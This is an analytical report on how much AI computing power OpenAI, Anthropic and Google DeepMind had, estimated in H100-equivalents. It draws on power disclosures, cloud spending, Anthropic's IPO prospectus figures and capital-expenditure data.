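OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. The 2025 figure is nearly half of its $34 billion total spending that year, according to Financial Times figures relayed by Stan (2026) in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*.

Epoch uses these bills for a second estimate. Each bill covers a whole year in which the fleet was growing, so Epoch first estimates how fast OpenAI was spending at the end of the year. It then divides by the cost of renting one H100e for a year:

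H100e = yearly spending rate ÷ (price per H100e-hour × 8,760 hours)

If spending grew at a constant percentage rate, the two bills imply that it reached about $24 billion a year by the end of 2025. Epoch's median from this method is 1.64 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 1.14 to 2.41 million. The median corresponds to a price of about $1.70 per H100e-hour. The count based on power is only 6% higher than this median.

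The two estimates aren't fully independent, because in May 2026 Epoch gave their agreement as one of its reasons for reading the 1.9 gigawatts as IT power. If the figure was facility power, the count based on power would be up to 30% lower, well below the median from the cloud bill but still within the interval.

The methods agree less well for the end of 2024. The estimate from the cloud bill is 506,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 297,000 to 773,000. The estimate from power is 384,000, with an interval of 276,000 to 485,000.

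Price probably explains part of the gap. Epoch converts OpenAI's spending into chips at the rental prices of the time, and the price of an H100 on a one-year contract fell from about $3 an hour in 2023 to a little over $2 during 2024. OpenAI was probably still paying for some chips under contracts signed before the fall. It also had A100s, which would have to rent for about 70 cents an hour to match the price per H100e of an H100 at $2.20. If OpenAI paid more than the going rate, it got fewer chips for its money than Epoch's conversion implies.

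However, OpenAI would have had to pay much more per H100e-hour in 2024 than in 2025. A fleet that grew at a steady percentage rate from 103,000 to 384,000 H100e over 2024 would have averaged about 215,000, so a bill of $6.8 billion would be about $3.60 per H100e-hour. The same calculation for 2025 gives about $2.10. Since $3.60 is above even the 2023 hourly price of an H100, the bill may also have included storage and other services. The timing of spending may also matter, because if most of the increase during 2025 came late in the year, OpenAI was spending less at the end of 2024 than a smooth curve suggests.

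Epoch relies on the power figures for both years because OpenAI disclosed its year-end capacity directly, while estimating from the bills requires more assumptions. That choice seems right for 2025, but the gap in 2024 suggests that 384,000 may be low.

Nvidia's annual report for the year to January 2026 provides a looser check. In it, Nvidia said that one "AI research and deployment company" had contributed a "meaningful amount" of its revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. The company is almost certainly OpenAI, which describes itself in those words. Companies often disclose customers that account for more than 10% of revenue, but Nvidia didn't say whether this one did. Epoch estimates that Nvidia had sold over 13 million H100e by the end of 2025, and 1.74 million would be about 13% of that.

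### Microsoft's servers, and the split between research and inference

Epoch thinks OpenAI's power figures probably leave out the chips that run OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. Its high estimate is that those chips equal about 25% of OpenAI's own fleet, which would add 435,000 H100e and bring the total to about 2.2 million. Four months earlier, Epoch had used 25% as its central guess and 50% as its upper bound.

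If OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts already include Microsoft's chips, adding those chips would count them twice, and the fleet that OpenAI itself rents could be as small as 1.4 million H100e.

The main reason to count Microsoft's chips was that OpenAI received a share of the revenue they earned, although it probably made much less profit on this than on its own inference. On 27 April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement that keeps Microsoft as its primary cloud partner. Epoch reports that OpenAI no longer receives any share of the revenue from models that Microsoft hosts. There is now little reason to include those chips in OpenAI's available fleet, because OpenAI earns no revenue from them and probably has no say in how Microsoft uses them.

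OpenAI spent about $8 billion on compute for research and training in 2025, half of its total compute bill. Epoch applies the same share to OpenAI's year-end fleet and gets about 900,000 H100e for research, which leaves a similar number for inference. The research share was higher in 2024, and Epoch has estimated that most of that year's research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs.

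An even split of the money may not divide the chips evenly. Friar wrote that OpenAI trains its frontier models on premium hardware and serves high-volume work on cheaper infrastructure, so a dollar may buy a different amount of computing power for each purpose.

### Planned spending and the likely fleet in late 2026

Friar's January figures appear to be the latest OpenAI has published for its total running capacity. The company has also filed for a stock market listing, but the filing is confidential (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*), so outsiders can't yet use it to update the count.

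Spending is the best clue to the fleet's current size. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified in court in May that the company expected to spend $50 billion on computing power in 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Spend $50 Billion on Computing in 2026, Brockman Says* (2026). That is about three times what it spent in 2025. If spending rises steadily through the year and totals $50 billion, it will reach an annual rate of about $83 billion by the end of December. At $1.70 per H100e-hour, this would pay for 5.6 million H100e. But Epoch noted in May that rental prices had risen by about 30% in 2026, and if OpenAI had to pay the whole increase, the same money would pay for 4.3 million.

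Power forecasts give a slightly higher range. Outside forecasters cited by Epoch expected OpenAI to have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026. If all the new capacity ran chips as efficient as GB200s, the fleet would reach 5.5 to 6.7 million H100e. These projections rest on plans made early in the year, and a few months' delay at one or two large sites would lower them considerably.

### Abilene and the rest of Stargate

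The chips at Abilene are the best-documented part of OpenAI's fleet. Abilene is the first site of Stargate, a $500 billion data centre programme involving OpenAI, Oracle and the investment company SoftBank. Oracle owns the chips there and OpenAI uses them. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 at the site, according to its *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026).

On 10 September 2026, Oracle told investors that it had delivered six of the campus's eight buildings, with 618 megawatts in total. Epoch takes this to be IT power and converts it to 764,000 H100e. Since 1 November, Epoch has also counted the last two buildings as running, although Oracle gave no date for them. This brings Abilene to 824 megawatts and 1.02 million H100e.

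Epoch bases its date for the last building, Building 8, on satellite images. In March 2026 the building looked about as finished as Building 3 had in September 2025, and Epoch expected it to take the same seven months to start running. But Epoch's own timeline has Building 3 starting operations in late May, eight months after the earlier image. Counting eight months from March gives late November for Building 8, so it is probably running by now, but the margin is small.

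Estimates for Abilene have previously counted capacity as running before it was. On 17 April, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) put the site's running capacity at 0.6 gigawatts of facility power, from four buildings. Five days later, Oracle indicated that only 200 megawatts of IT power was operational, and Epoch halved its estimate.

None of Stargate's six other US sites was running in April. Together with Abilene, they should exceed 9 gigawatts of facility power, most of it due by the end of 2028. The developer of the site in Shackelford County, Texas, planned to hand over its first building in late 2026, but Epoch points out that a building must be fitted out after the handover before it is fully operational.

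### What OpenAI has contracted for

OpenAI's announcements usually concern capacity it has arranged to use in future. In April 2026, it announced that it had passed its goal of securing 10 gigawatts in the United States by 2029. Ten gigawatts is about five times the capacity it had running at the end of 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal* reported that OpenAI had contracted for 3 of those gigawatts in the previous 90 days, including 2 from Amazon. But OpenAI had also decided against expanding a Stargate site in Texas, paused a British project because of energy costs and dropped a Norwegian one.

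The largest contract since then is for a campus in Pike County, Ohio, which SoftBank's subsidiary SB Energy will build and own. The 20-year lease covers about 8 gigawatts of IT power, enough for almost 10 million H100e at the GB200's efficiency. The 10 gigawatts in the title of *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) refers to the new energy infrastructure for the site. OpenAI expects the first 800 megawatts in 2028 and the rest by 2032, and it will pay only as SB Energy completes the capacity. The project still depends on permits and financing, and Nvidia is providing credit support for the first 4.25 gigawatts.

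OpenAI also has a partnership with AMD for roughly 6 gigawatts. Fortune (2025) reported that the partnership would put hundreds of thousands of AMD chips in the Stargate campuses. In November 2026, the cloud company TensorWave agreed to supply 457 megawatts under this partnership. Dina (2026) reported in *TensorWave will supply OpenAI with 457MW of AMD-powered AI capacity* that the first part should come online in the first half of 2027 and the rest by early 2028.

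| Capacity | Size | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Abilene, first six buildings | 618 MW (IT) | Running, on Oracle's figures |
| Abilene, last two buildings | 206 MW (IT) | Probably running; Epoch's estimate |
| Six other US Stargate sites | About 8 GW (facility) | Under development; none running in April 2026 |
| Amazon | 2 GW | Contracted |
| AMD partnership | About 6 GW | Contracted |
| TensorWave, part of the AMD partnership | 457 MW | Contracted; first capacity due in early to mid-2027 |
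| Pike County, Ohio | About 8 GW (IT) | Contracted; first capacity due in 2028 |
| Project Camellia, Georgia | 3.2 GW | Planned |

The size given for Georgia comes from *OpenAI is spending $30 billion* (Collins, 2026). Adding up the rows would overstate OpenAI's future fleet, because some rows count the same capacity. For example, many of the chips covered by the AMD partnership will go into Stargate buildings that have their own rows. The table also omits most of the computing capacity OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, which it rented in data centres outside Stargate.

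OpenAI's plans for the next few years have grown. Epoch cites an internal forecast of "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. In February, OpenAI gave investors a figure of about $600 billion for spending up to 2030, and the figure in a July presentation was about $856 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). Some of the increase may reflect a change of definition, since the first figure was for compute and the second for computing power and infrastructure.

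Any new gigawatt figure from OpenAI will be harder to convert into a chip count than the last one. Friar (2026), in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, listed Amazon, AMD, Broadcom and the chip start-up Cerebras among the company's suppliers, and presented the first test results for Jalapeño, an inference chip that OpenAI designed. Estimators can't use Nvidia's sales mix to infer how many of these other chips OpenAI is running. They will need to know how much of the power each type uses, and neither Friar's essay nor the deals announced so far give that breakdown.

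## Anthropic: a rival's memo, cloud bills and a stock market filing

Anthropic already depends on a mix of chip types, which OpenAI is only starting to adopt. In 2025 Anthropic rented Trainiums, TPUs and Nvidia GPUs, mainly from Amazon and Google, and in 2026 it added CoreWeave and SpaceX as suppliers. No single seller's accounts cover this fleet. Epoch used Nvidia's sales mix to convert OpenAI's power into chips, but that mix applies to only part of Anthropic's fleet.

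Epoch AI had no power figure from Anthropic, so it based its estimate of 1.19 million H100e on one from OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor. In a memo to its investors, OpenAI estimated that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of data centre capacity at the end of 2025.

### From 1.4 gigawatts to 1.19 million H100e

Epoch first divides the power between Trainium chips and Nvidia's newer GPUs, which do more arithmetic per watt. It bases the split on Project Rainier, Amazon's programme of Trainium data centres for Anthropic. Epoch estimates that the main Rainier campus had more than 600 megawatts of IT power in late 2025, so it assigns about half of Anthropic's total power to Trainium2. A Trainium2 needs about 871 watts of IT power and counts as 0.66 H100e, which works out at 754 H100e per megawatt.

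The other half went to Nvidia GPUs and TPUs. Epoch borrows the Nvidia mix from its OpenAI model, with 1.48 Hoppers for every Blackwell:

(1.48 × 1 + 2.53) H100e ÷ (1.48 × 1,453 + 2,090) watts ≈ 945 H100e per megawatt

Google's TPU fleet comes out at about 1,009 H100e per megawatt. The two figures are so close that Epoch uses their midpoint, 977, for every chip that isn't a Trainium. Epoch therefore doesn't need to know how many of Anthropic's other chips were TPUs, and there is little evidence about that.

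| Step | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| IT power | 1,377 MW | 992 to 1,889 MW |
| Trainium2's share of the power | 52% | 35% to 70% |
| H100e per MW, Trainium2 | 754 × 1.01 | × 0.85 to × 1.21 |
| H100e per MW, Nvidia and TPU | 977 × 1.00 | × 0.80 to × 1.26 |
| H100e per MW, whole fleet | 865 | 747 to 1,019 |
| Fleet at the end of 2025 | 1.19 million H100e | 842,000 to 1.72 million |

The blend is 0.52 × 754 × 1.01 + 0.48 × 977, or about 865 H100e per megawatt. Multiplying that by 1,377 megawatts gives 1.19 million H100e.

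The estimate depends little on the Trainium share, which looks like the shakiest guess in the table. Epoch found that raising the share from 20% to 80% lowers the median from 1.3 million to 1.11 million. Most of the interval's width comes from uncertainty about power. If Anthropic had exactly 1,377 megawatts, uncertainty about the chips would leave a range of about 1.03 to 1.40 million.

The total includes chips that run Claude for customers of Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. Anthropic reportedly paid those companies $360 million in revenue shares in 2025, from which Epoch infers that they sold roughly $1 billion of Claude services, or 20% to 25% of Anthropic's inference revenue. Since more than half of Anthropic's compute spending went to research and training, Epoch estimates that those sales used roughly 10% of the fleet, or about 120,000 H100e.

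### How much weight the memo can bear

OpenAI wrote the memo for people whose money it wanted to keep, and a large lead in compute was a selling point, so it had more reason to understate Anthropic's capacity than to overstate it. OpenAI also competes for the same data centres and chips, so it may be better informed than most outsiders. But it was still estimating another company's capacity, and Epoch allows for a much larger error in that estimate than in OpenAI's statement about its own capacity.

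*AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post that draws on reporting by The Information, also puts Anthropic at 1.4 gigawatts in 2025, growing to 5 gigawatts in 2026. This is weak support for the memo, since the 2025 figure may well come from it.

Anthropic's cloud bill is a better test, and it points to a smaller fleet. Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, 42% of OpenAI's $16.3 billion, while the memo implies that it had about 75% as much power as OpenAI. Comparing year-end spending rates narrows the gap only slightly. If Anthropic's spending grew at a constant percentage rate from the $2.5 billion it reportedly spent in 2024, it reached about $10.8 billion a year by the end of 2025, or 45% of OpenAI's rate. At the $1.70 per H100e-hour that fits OpenAI's bill, this would pay for only about 720,000 H100e, below the bottom of Epoch's interval.

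Epoch lists several possible explanations, and they are not equally good.

The fleet may have grown mostly late in the year, in which case the annual bill would not include most of the cost of the new chips. At the steepest growth Epoch considers likely, spending would have reached about $13 billion a year by December. That would rent 880,000 H100e at $1.70 an hour each, which explains only part of the gap.

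Anthropic's chips may also have been cheaper to rent. Amazon and Google don't pay Nvidia's margin on the accelerators they design, so they can rent them out for less. At $1.30 per H100e-hour, the $13 billion would pay for about 1.15 million H100e, close to Epoch's median. Late growth and cheap chips could together explain the discrepancy, though each would have to be near the favourable end of its plausible range.

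Differences in power efficiency explain very little. OpenAI's fleet averaged about 890 H100e per megawatt and Anthropic's about 865, so converting power to chips lowers Anthropic's share only from about 73% to 68%.

The last possibility is that the power figure and the bill measure different things. For example, the 1.4 gigawatts might be facility power. At a PUE of 1.4, that would mean 1.0 gigawatt of IT power, or 53% of OpenAI's, and a fleet of about 865,000 H100e. Epoch has no separate step for this possibility, but it set the lower end of its power range at 1.0 gigawatt partly to cover it.

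### Project Rainier

The number of chips at known sites provides a check independent of the memo and the bill. Epoch estimates that the Rainier campus in Indiana held about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, or 470,000 H100e. According to many reports, Amazon built the campus for Anthropic, so Epoch presumes that Anthropic was its only user or by far the largest.

Amazon has another large data centre in Mississippi, with about 200,000 H100e. At least one industry analyst says it also holds Trainiums for Anthropic. Epoch thinks Anthropic is likely to be the only user there but is less sure than it is about Indiana. It concludes that Anthropic was getting 500,000 to 700,000 H100e from the two campuses.

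These counts make the lowest estimates from the cloud bill hard to believe. A total of 720,000 H100e would leave 250,000 for all of Anthropic's Nvidia GPUs and TPUs if Anthropic used only the Indiana campus, and about 50,000 if it used both. Epoch says Anthropic rented significant numbers of Nvidia chips and TPUs. The estimates are probably too low because Anthropic paid well under $1.70 per H100e-hour for its Trainiums.

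However, Rainier accounts for only 40% to 60% of the 1.19 million total, so the rest still depends on the memo. The Trainium counts also can't exceed the 1.4 million Trainium2s that Amazon said had "landed" by early 2026. Together the two campuses would hold about a million of them, a little over 70%. Epoch's model puts Anthropic's share at 58% in its central estimate. Either share is plausible, since Epoch calls Anthropic by far the chip's largest outside customer.

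### The 2024 figure

Epoch has no power figure for Anthropic at the end of 2024, so it relies on the cloud bills alone. These reportedly totaled $2.5 billion for 2024 and $6.8 billion for 2025, and Epoch allows for an error of about 20% in either direction.

The calculation requires Anthropic's annual rate of spending on 31 December 2024. Smooth growth between the two years gives about $4 billion, and other growth curves give between $2.5 billion and $5 billion. Epoch thinks the growth probably came late in 2025, which would lower the rate at the start of that year, so its median estimate is $3.58 billion.

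It then needs a price. Epoch assumes that Anthropic paid less than the going rate for a one-year H100 rental because it signed longer contracts and used cheaper chips, but that its bill also covered some things besides chips. Its median is $1.95 per H100e-hour:

$3.58 billion ÷ ($1.95 × 8,760 hours) ≈ 209,000 H100e

The 90% interval runs from 145,000 to 298,000.

Comparing this with the 1.19 million a year later gives growth of 5.7 times, which is probably too high because the first number is based on spending and the second on power, and the two methods give different results for Anthropic. At $1.70, the bills imply 720,000 to 880,000 H100e at the end of 2025, which would mean the fleet grew 3.4 to 4.2 times.

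### What the prospectus adds

Anthropic first publicly disclosed detailed costs on 26 October 2026, in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale. It amended the filing three times in November, and its shares began trading on 19 November, as CBS News reported in *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). As a listed company, Anthropic will have to publish its results every quarter, so estimators will get regular cost figures for it that they lack for OpenAI.

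The prospectus supports the earlier reports of Anthropic's cloud bill. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) notes that compute and infrastructure cost 160% of revenue in 2025. Epoch cites revenue of $4.5 billion, which puts the cost at $7.2 billion, slightly more than the reported $6.8 billion. The conflict with the memo is therefore unlikely to come from a badly misreported bill.

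Anthropic's compute costs have risen steeply since then. They were $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). The total for the first half was $8.945 billion, according to *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026). That leaves about $3.4 billion for the first quarter. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes $9.863 billion for the third quarter from the first amendment to the filing.

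Dividing each quarter's cost by a price and by the hours in the quarter gives a very rough fleet size. For the second quarter at $1.30 per H100e-hour:

$5.6 billion ÷ ($1.30 × 2,184 hours) ≈ 2.0 million H100e

The last two columns below repeat this division for each quarter. They are a rough conversion, not figures from the prospectus or from Epoch.

| Quarter of 2026 | Compute and infrastructure expense | Average fleet at $2.00 | Average fleet at $1.30 |
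|---|---|---|---|
| First | $3.4 billion | 0.8 million H100e | 1.2 million H100e |
| Second | $5.6 billion | 1.3 million H100e | 2.0 million H100e |
| Third | $9.9 billion | 2.2 million H100e | 3.4 million H100e |

The lower price is the bottom of the range that Epoch derives from SemiAnalysis's August 2025 survey of three-year Nvidia rentals, and the higher price is close to what Epoch thinks Anthropic paid in 2024. Anthropic is not known to have paid either price in 2026.

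The expense also covers infrastructure, so some of the money bought no accelerators. The result is an average over three months, and a fleet growing this fast ends the quarter well above its average. Some contracts may require Anthropic to pay for capacity it isn't using.

The third-quarter estimate depends on the price Anthropic paid for compute. According to the amended prospectus, $5.0 billion of that quarter's compute came under short-term commitments and "currently costs significantly more" than comparable compute under multi-year contracts. Much of it was probably the capacity Anthropic rents from SpaceX, including the Colossus data centres. If the short-term compute cost twice as much per H100e-hour as the rest, the estimate falls from 2.2–3.4 million H100e to about 1.7–2.6 million. Total compute costs rose 77% from the second quarter, but the fleet may have grown much less.

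The first-quarter cost can also be used to check the memo. If Anthropic already had 1.19 million H100e running on 31 December 2025 and did not shrink its fleet, it paid at most about $1.32 per H100e-hour over the next three months, including all other infrastructure. The fleet was almost certainly growing, so the true price would have been even lower. Such a low price is possible, but barely, for a company that gets half its computing from Trainiums. The spending therefore suggests that the fleet at the end of 2025 was more likely below Epoch's median than above it.

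### Research and serving customers

Most of Anthropic's first-half compute bill went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). OpenAI's split in 2025 was about even.

A third of $8.945 billion is just under $3 billion. If the chips divide in the same way as the money, fewer than about 650,000 of the 1.3 to 2.0 million H100e in the second-quarter calculation were serving customers. But they may not, because Anthropic uses software to assign jobs to different types of chip, and the company has a strong incentive to run each job on the chip that does it most cheaply.

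The prospectus, as quoted by Global Data Center Hub, says that demand has consistently exceeded the compute available and that Anthropic has underestimated its needs in the past. The shortage is partly deliberate. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company plans its purchases around a scenario near the 10th percentile of expected growth, so that it can still pay its bills if demand disappoints. When demand turns out higher, Anthropic has to buy the expensive short-term compute that dominated the third quarter.

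### Why the totals for future spending disagree

Press reports on the prospectus gave different totals for what Anthropic has promised to spend. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, gave $441 billion in the headline, Forlini gave $542 billion to $567 billion, and Downing gave $800 billion in the headline.

The first version of the prospectus caused much of the confusion, because it left the overall total blank. It gave several partial figures instead, some of which overlap. Global Data Center Hub set them out:

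| Commitment | Amount |
|---|---|
| Fixed or minimum purchases, at 31 December 2025 | $54.6 billion |
| Fixed or minimum purchases, at 30 June 2026 | $265.6 billion |
| Leases signed but not started, at 31 December 2025 | $50.2 billion |
| Leases signed but not started, at 30 June 2026 | $321.4 billion |
| Minimum obligations added after 30 June 2026 | about $245 billion |
| Estimated TPU compute for 2028 to 2031, outside the commitments table | $125–150 billion |

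Anthropic's purchase commitments and unstarted leases came to only about $105 billion on 31 December 2025, so it cannot have signed the $417 billion deal with various providers that Forlini dates to that day. Forlini's higher total then adds the $125 billion to $150 billion of TPU compute, which the prospectus presents as an estimate and leaves out of its table of commitments.

Anthropic filled in the blank on 2 November with a total of about $895.4 billion for purchases and leases, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The second amendment, on 10 November, raised this to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The $900.9 billion figure is the one to use because it is the company's own total and the most recent of those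 above.

Even so, converting the whole $900.9 billion into a number of chips would be a mistake. The total also covers buildings and power. Only about half of it, $451.6 billion, falls before the end of 2030, and the rest runs to 2045, long after today's accelerators will have worn out. About $213.8 billion of the earlier $895.4 billion was for arrangements that are conditional or can still be terminated. For instance, Cape Fear Advisors report that $34.9 billion of a commitment to the cloud company Lambda ends if Lambda fails to secure the lease on its facility.

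Under contracts it has already signed, Anthropic expects to pay $70.7 billion in the 12 months after 30 September 2026, compared with about $39 billion a year at the third quarter's rate. Its compute spending would therefore nearly double, although some of the payments may be for capacity that arrives later.

### The large contracts, and when their capacity arrives

Anthropic must pay three cloud companies at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, according to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. The payments become due only as each company delivers capacity. The minimums are $121.3 billion for Google, $110.0 billion for Amazon and $44.9 billion for Microsoft.

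Few of these contracts have a publicly stated capacity in gigawatts. *Meet the father of Claude*, from inter.capital, lists up to 5 gigawatts from Amazon over ten years, in a deal that *Anthropic IPO Preview* dates to 20 April 2026. *Meet the father of Claude* also lists about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity from Google and Broadcom, which Anthropic announced on 6 April. Microsoft's contract began in November 2025 as a commitment by Anthropic to buy $30 billion of Azure services.

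| Supplier | Capacity | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon (Trainium) | Up to 5 GW | Over ten years from 2026 |
| Google and Broadcom (TPU) | About 3.5 GW | 2027 to 2031 |
| Microsoft (Azure) | At least $44.9 billion; no gigawatt figure | Not stated |
| TeraWulf, Kentucky (data centre lease) | About 401 MW | Delivered across 2027 and 2028 |

Cape Fear Advisors found the Kentucky lease in a filing by the landlord and reported it in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. At Anthropic's 2025 average of 865 H100e per megawatt, Amazon's 5 gigawatts would power about 4.3 million H100e and the 3.5 gigawatts of TPUs about 3 million. Both estimates are probably too low because newer chips do more arithmetic per watt, but Amazon's 5 gigawatts is a maximum.

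Little of this capacity seems due in 2026. Cape Fear Advisors' summary of the longer-term commitments table lists payments of $5.2 billion in the last quarter of 2026, $29.2 billion in 2027 and $44.4 billion in 2028. The fourth-quarter figure is only slightly more than the roughly $4.9 billion that compute outside short-term commitments cost in the third quarter. The table leaves out leases that have not started, but it suggests that any large increase in the fleet before the end of the year would have to come mostly from short-term compute. The forecast of 5 gigawatts in 2026, or about 4.3 million H100e at the 2025 average, therefore looks demanding, because SpaceX would have to deliver, on time, nearly everything it has agreed to.

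### Anthropic's own data centres

Anthropic has also begun to arrange data centres for itself, under a plan it calls Anthropic Direct. It still owns very little. Partners, including the developer Fluidstack, find the land and power and run the buildings, and Anthropic leases the chips inside them. Anthropic says the first such site started operating in 2026.

Under the plan, Anthropic commits to the building and its power first, because those take longest to obtain, and chooses the chips later, when it knows more about its needs. A cloud contract combines these two decisions. Some of the power and data centre arrangements last 20 years, while Anthropic's leases of equipment from Broadcom last five, so one building may hold several generations of chips. Anthropic can also choose among four chip families, since it now runs AMD's GPUs as well as Nvidia's, Trainiums and TPUs.

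This makes the fleet harder to count. Epoch estimates Meta's and Oracle's purchases from their capital spending, but that method doesn't work for Anthropic, which spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. A lease like the one in Kentucky sets the site's power capacity but not which chips it will hold. If the 401 megawatts there refers to IT power, the site could hold about 300,000 H100e of Trainium2s or 490,000 H100e of GB200s.

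Ownership is also becoming less clear. According to Cape Fear Advisors, a financing company with about $35 billion of debt, $29 billion of it guaranteed by Broadcom, bought TPUs and leases them to Anthropic. These TPUs count toward the fleet available to Anthropic but not the fleet Google owns, so Epoch can't assign them to Google as it could every TPU sold through 2025.

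## Google: the largest owned fleet, and the share its AI lab gets

Google probably owns more AI computing power than any other company. Epoch AI estimates that Google had about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world's total. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the computing power they use, but Google buys its own chips, so outsiders can estimate its whole fleet from its purchases. The share available to Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, is harder to estimate. Epoch's central estimate is 1.58 million H100e, but Google doesn't publish the figure, and two of the estimate's inputs are largely guesswork.

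### Why Google's fleet is so large

TPUs provide about three quarters of Google's computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* The other hyperscalers rely mainly on Nvidia's GPUs. The table gives Epoch's estimates of what Google owned.

| Chips | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 90% interval, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPUs | 916,000 H100e | 3.73 million H100e | 3.07 to 4.55 million |
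| Nvidia GPUs | 433,000 H100e | 1.23 million H100e | 0.95 to 1.58 million |
| Total | 1.36 million H100e | 4.98 million H100e | 4.25 to 5.85 million |

The rows don't add up exactly because the median of a sum usually differs a little from the sum of the medians.

Google can afford so many chips partly because TPUs are cheap. At Epoch's median prices, Google pays Broadcom about $5,200 per H100e for a TPUv7 and about $4,400 for a v6e. At $37,000, a GB200 costs about $14,600 per H100e, so a dollar spent on TPUs buys roughly three times as much peak arithmetic. The advantage shrinks once servers, buildings and electricity are included. SemiAnalysis, as cited by Epoch AI, estimates that a TPUv7 costs 44% less per hour to own and run than the similarly fast GB200.

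The low price is also the main weakness of the count. Epoch AI divides Google's estimated spending on TPUs by a price that depends on Broadcom's profit margin, which nobody outside the two companies knows. If a TPUv7 costs $5,000 to produce, $12 billion buys 1.2 million chips at a 50% margin ($10,000 each) but only 840,000 at a 65% margin (about $14,300 each).

Capital spending offers a loose check on these estimates. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $91.4 billion on property and equipment in 2025. According to Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026), the vast majority went to technical infrastructure, and about 60% of that went to servers, so Alphabet spent perhaps $50 billion to $55 billion on servers. Epoch estimates that Google added about 2.8 million H100e of TPUs and 0.8 million H100e of Nvidia GPUs that year. At the prices above, the TPUs would have cost $12 billion to $15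 billion and the GPUs about $12 billion.

The chips would thus have taken about half the server budget, leaving the rest for memory, ordinary processors and servers without accelerators. That split is plausible, but a TPU count 50% higher would also have fitted the budget, so the check rules out only very large errors.

### From 5 million H100e to 1.58 million

Epoch works down from Google's owned fleet to DeepMind's available fleet in three steps. It first removes the chips that aren't running yet. Then it divides the running chips between Google Cloud, which serves outside customers, and Google's internal uses. Finally it estimates DeepMind's share of each part:

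DeepMind's fleet = running fleet × (Cloud share × DeepMind's share of Cloud + internal share × DeepMind's share of internal use)

| Step | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Owned fleet | 4.98 million H100e | 4.25 to 5.85 million |
| Share in operation | 0.69 | 0.55 to 0.88 |
| Running fleet | 3.42 million H100e | 2.62 to 4.55 million |
| Google Cloud's share | 50% | 45% to 55% |
| DeepMind's share of the Cloud half | 35% | 20% to 61% |
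| DeepMind's share of the internal half | 57% | 40% to 81% |
| DeepMind's share of the running fleet | 46% | 32% to 67% |
| DeepMind's available fleet | 1.58 million H100e | 1.01 to 2.55 million |

Google's running fleet is split evenly between Cloud and internal use, with about 1.71 million H100e in each half. DeepMind gets 35% of the Cloud half, about 600,000 H100e, to run Gemini for businesses. It also gets 57% of the internal half, about 970,000, for research, training and Gemini for consumers. That leaves about 1.1 million for Cloud's other customers and 740,000 for the rest of Google.

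The 0.69 allows for the deployment lag. It may be somewhat low for Google, which builds most of its own data centres and can plan them around its chip deliveries. Anat Ashkenazi, Alphabet's finance chief, told an investor conference in March that the company tries to match data centres to chip deliveries as closely as possible, so that chips don't sit in a warehouse for months (Alphabet (2026)). She gave no figures for how often Google achieves this.

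### The half that serves Google Cloud

Google has published a rough figure for only one of the three shares. At the March conference, Ashkenazi said that "approximately half or just over half" of Alphabet's machine learning compute would go to Cloud in 2026. For 2025, Epoch AI relies on a news report that Google expected to give Cloud around half of its computing capacity. Both figures are forecasts, and Google doesn't seem to have reported the actual split.

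Google also hasn't said what it was dividing in half, which could be chips, electrical power, money or peak arithmetic. A split by power would be nearly the same as a split by H100e, because Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs do similar amounts of arithmetic per watt. A split by cost could be very different. At the chip prices above, Google's 1.23 million H100e of Nvidia GPUs cost about as much as its 3.73 million H100e of TPUs. Ashkenazi said that Alphabet mostly uses TPUs internally, so the GPUs are probably concentrated in Cloud. If Cloud used all the GPUs and no TPUs, it would have about half of the fleet by cost but about a quarter by H100e.

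That case is too extreme, since Cloud rents TPUs to Anthropic and others. Even so, Epoch's range of 45% to 55% looks narrow, given that we don't know what unit the statement uses. But the error would have little effect on the DeepMind estimate. If Cloud's share were 25% and the other two shares stayed the same, DeepMind's fleet would rise only from 1.57 million to 1.76 million H100e, because DeepMind gets a substantial part of both halves.

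DeepMind's share of the Cloud half matters more. Cloud rents out TPUs and GPUs and also sells Gemini access to programmers and through office subscriptions. Epoch counts the chips that run Gemini as DeepMind's and excludes the chips Cloud rents out.

Epoch estimates an upper limit on the computing power used by Gemini's business customers by comparing Google with its competitors. The investment firm Menlo Ventures, a backer of Anthropic, ranked Anthropic first in the market for business AI, followed by OpenAI and Google. Epoch accepts the order but not Menlo's exact market shares. Since Anthropic probably used fewer than 1 million H100e for all its inference at the end of 2025, Epoch concludes that Gemini's business customers are unlikely to have used more than that.

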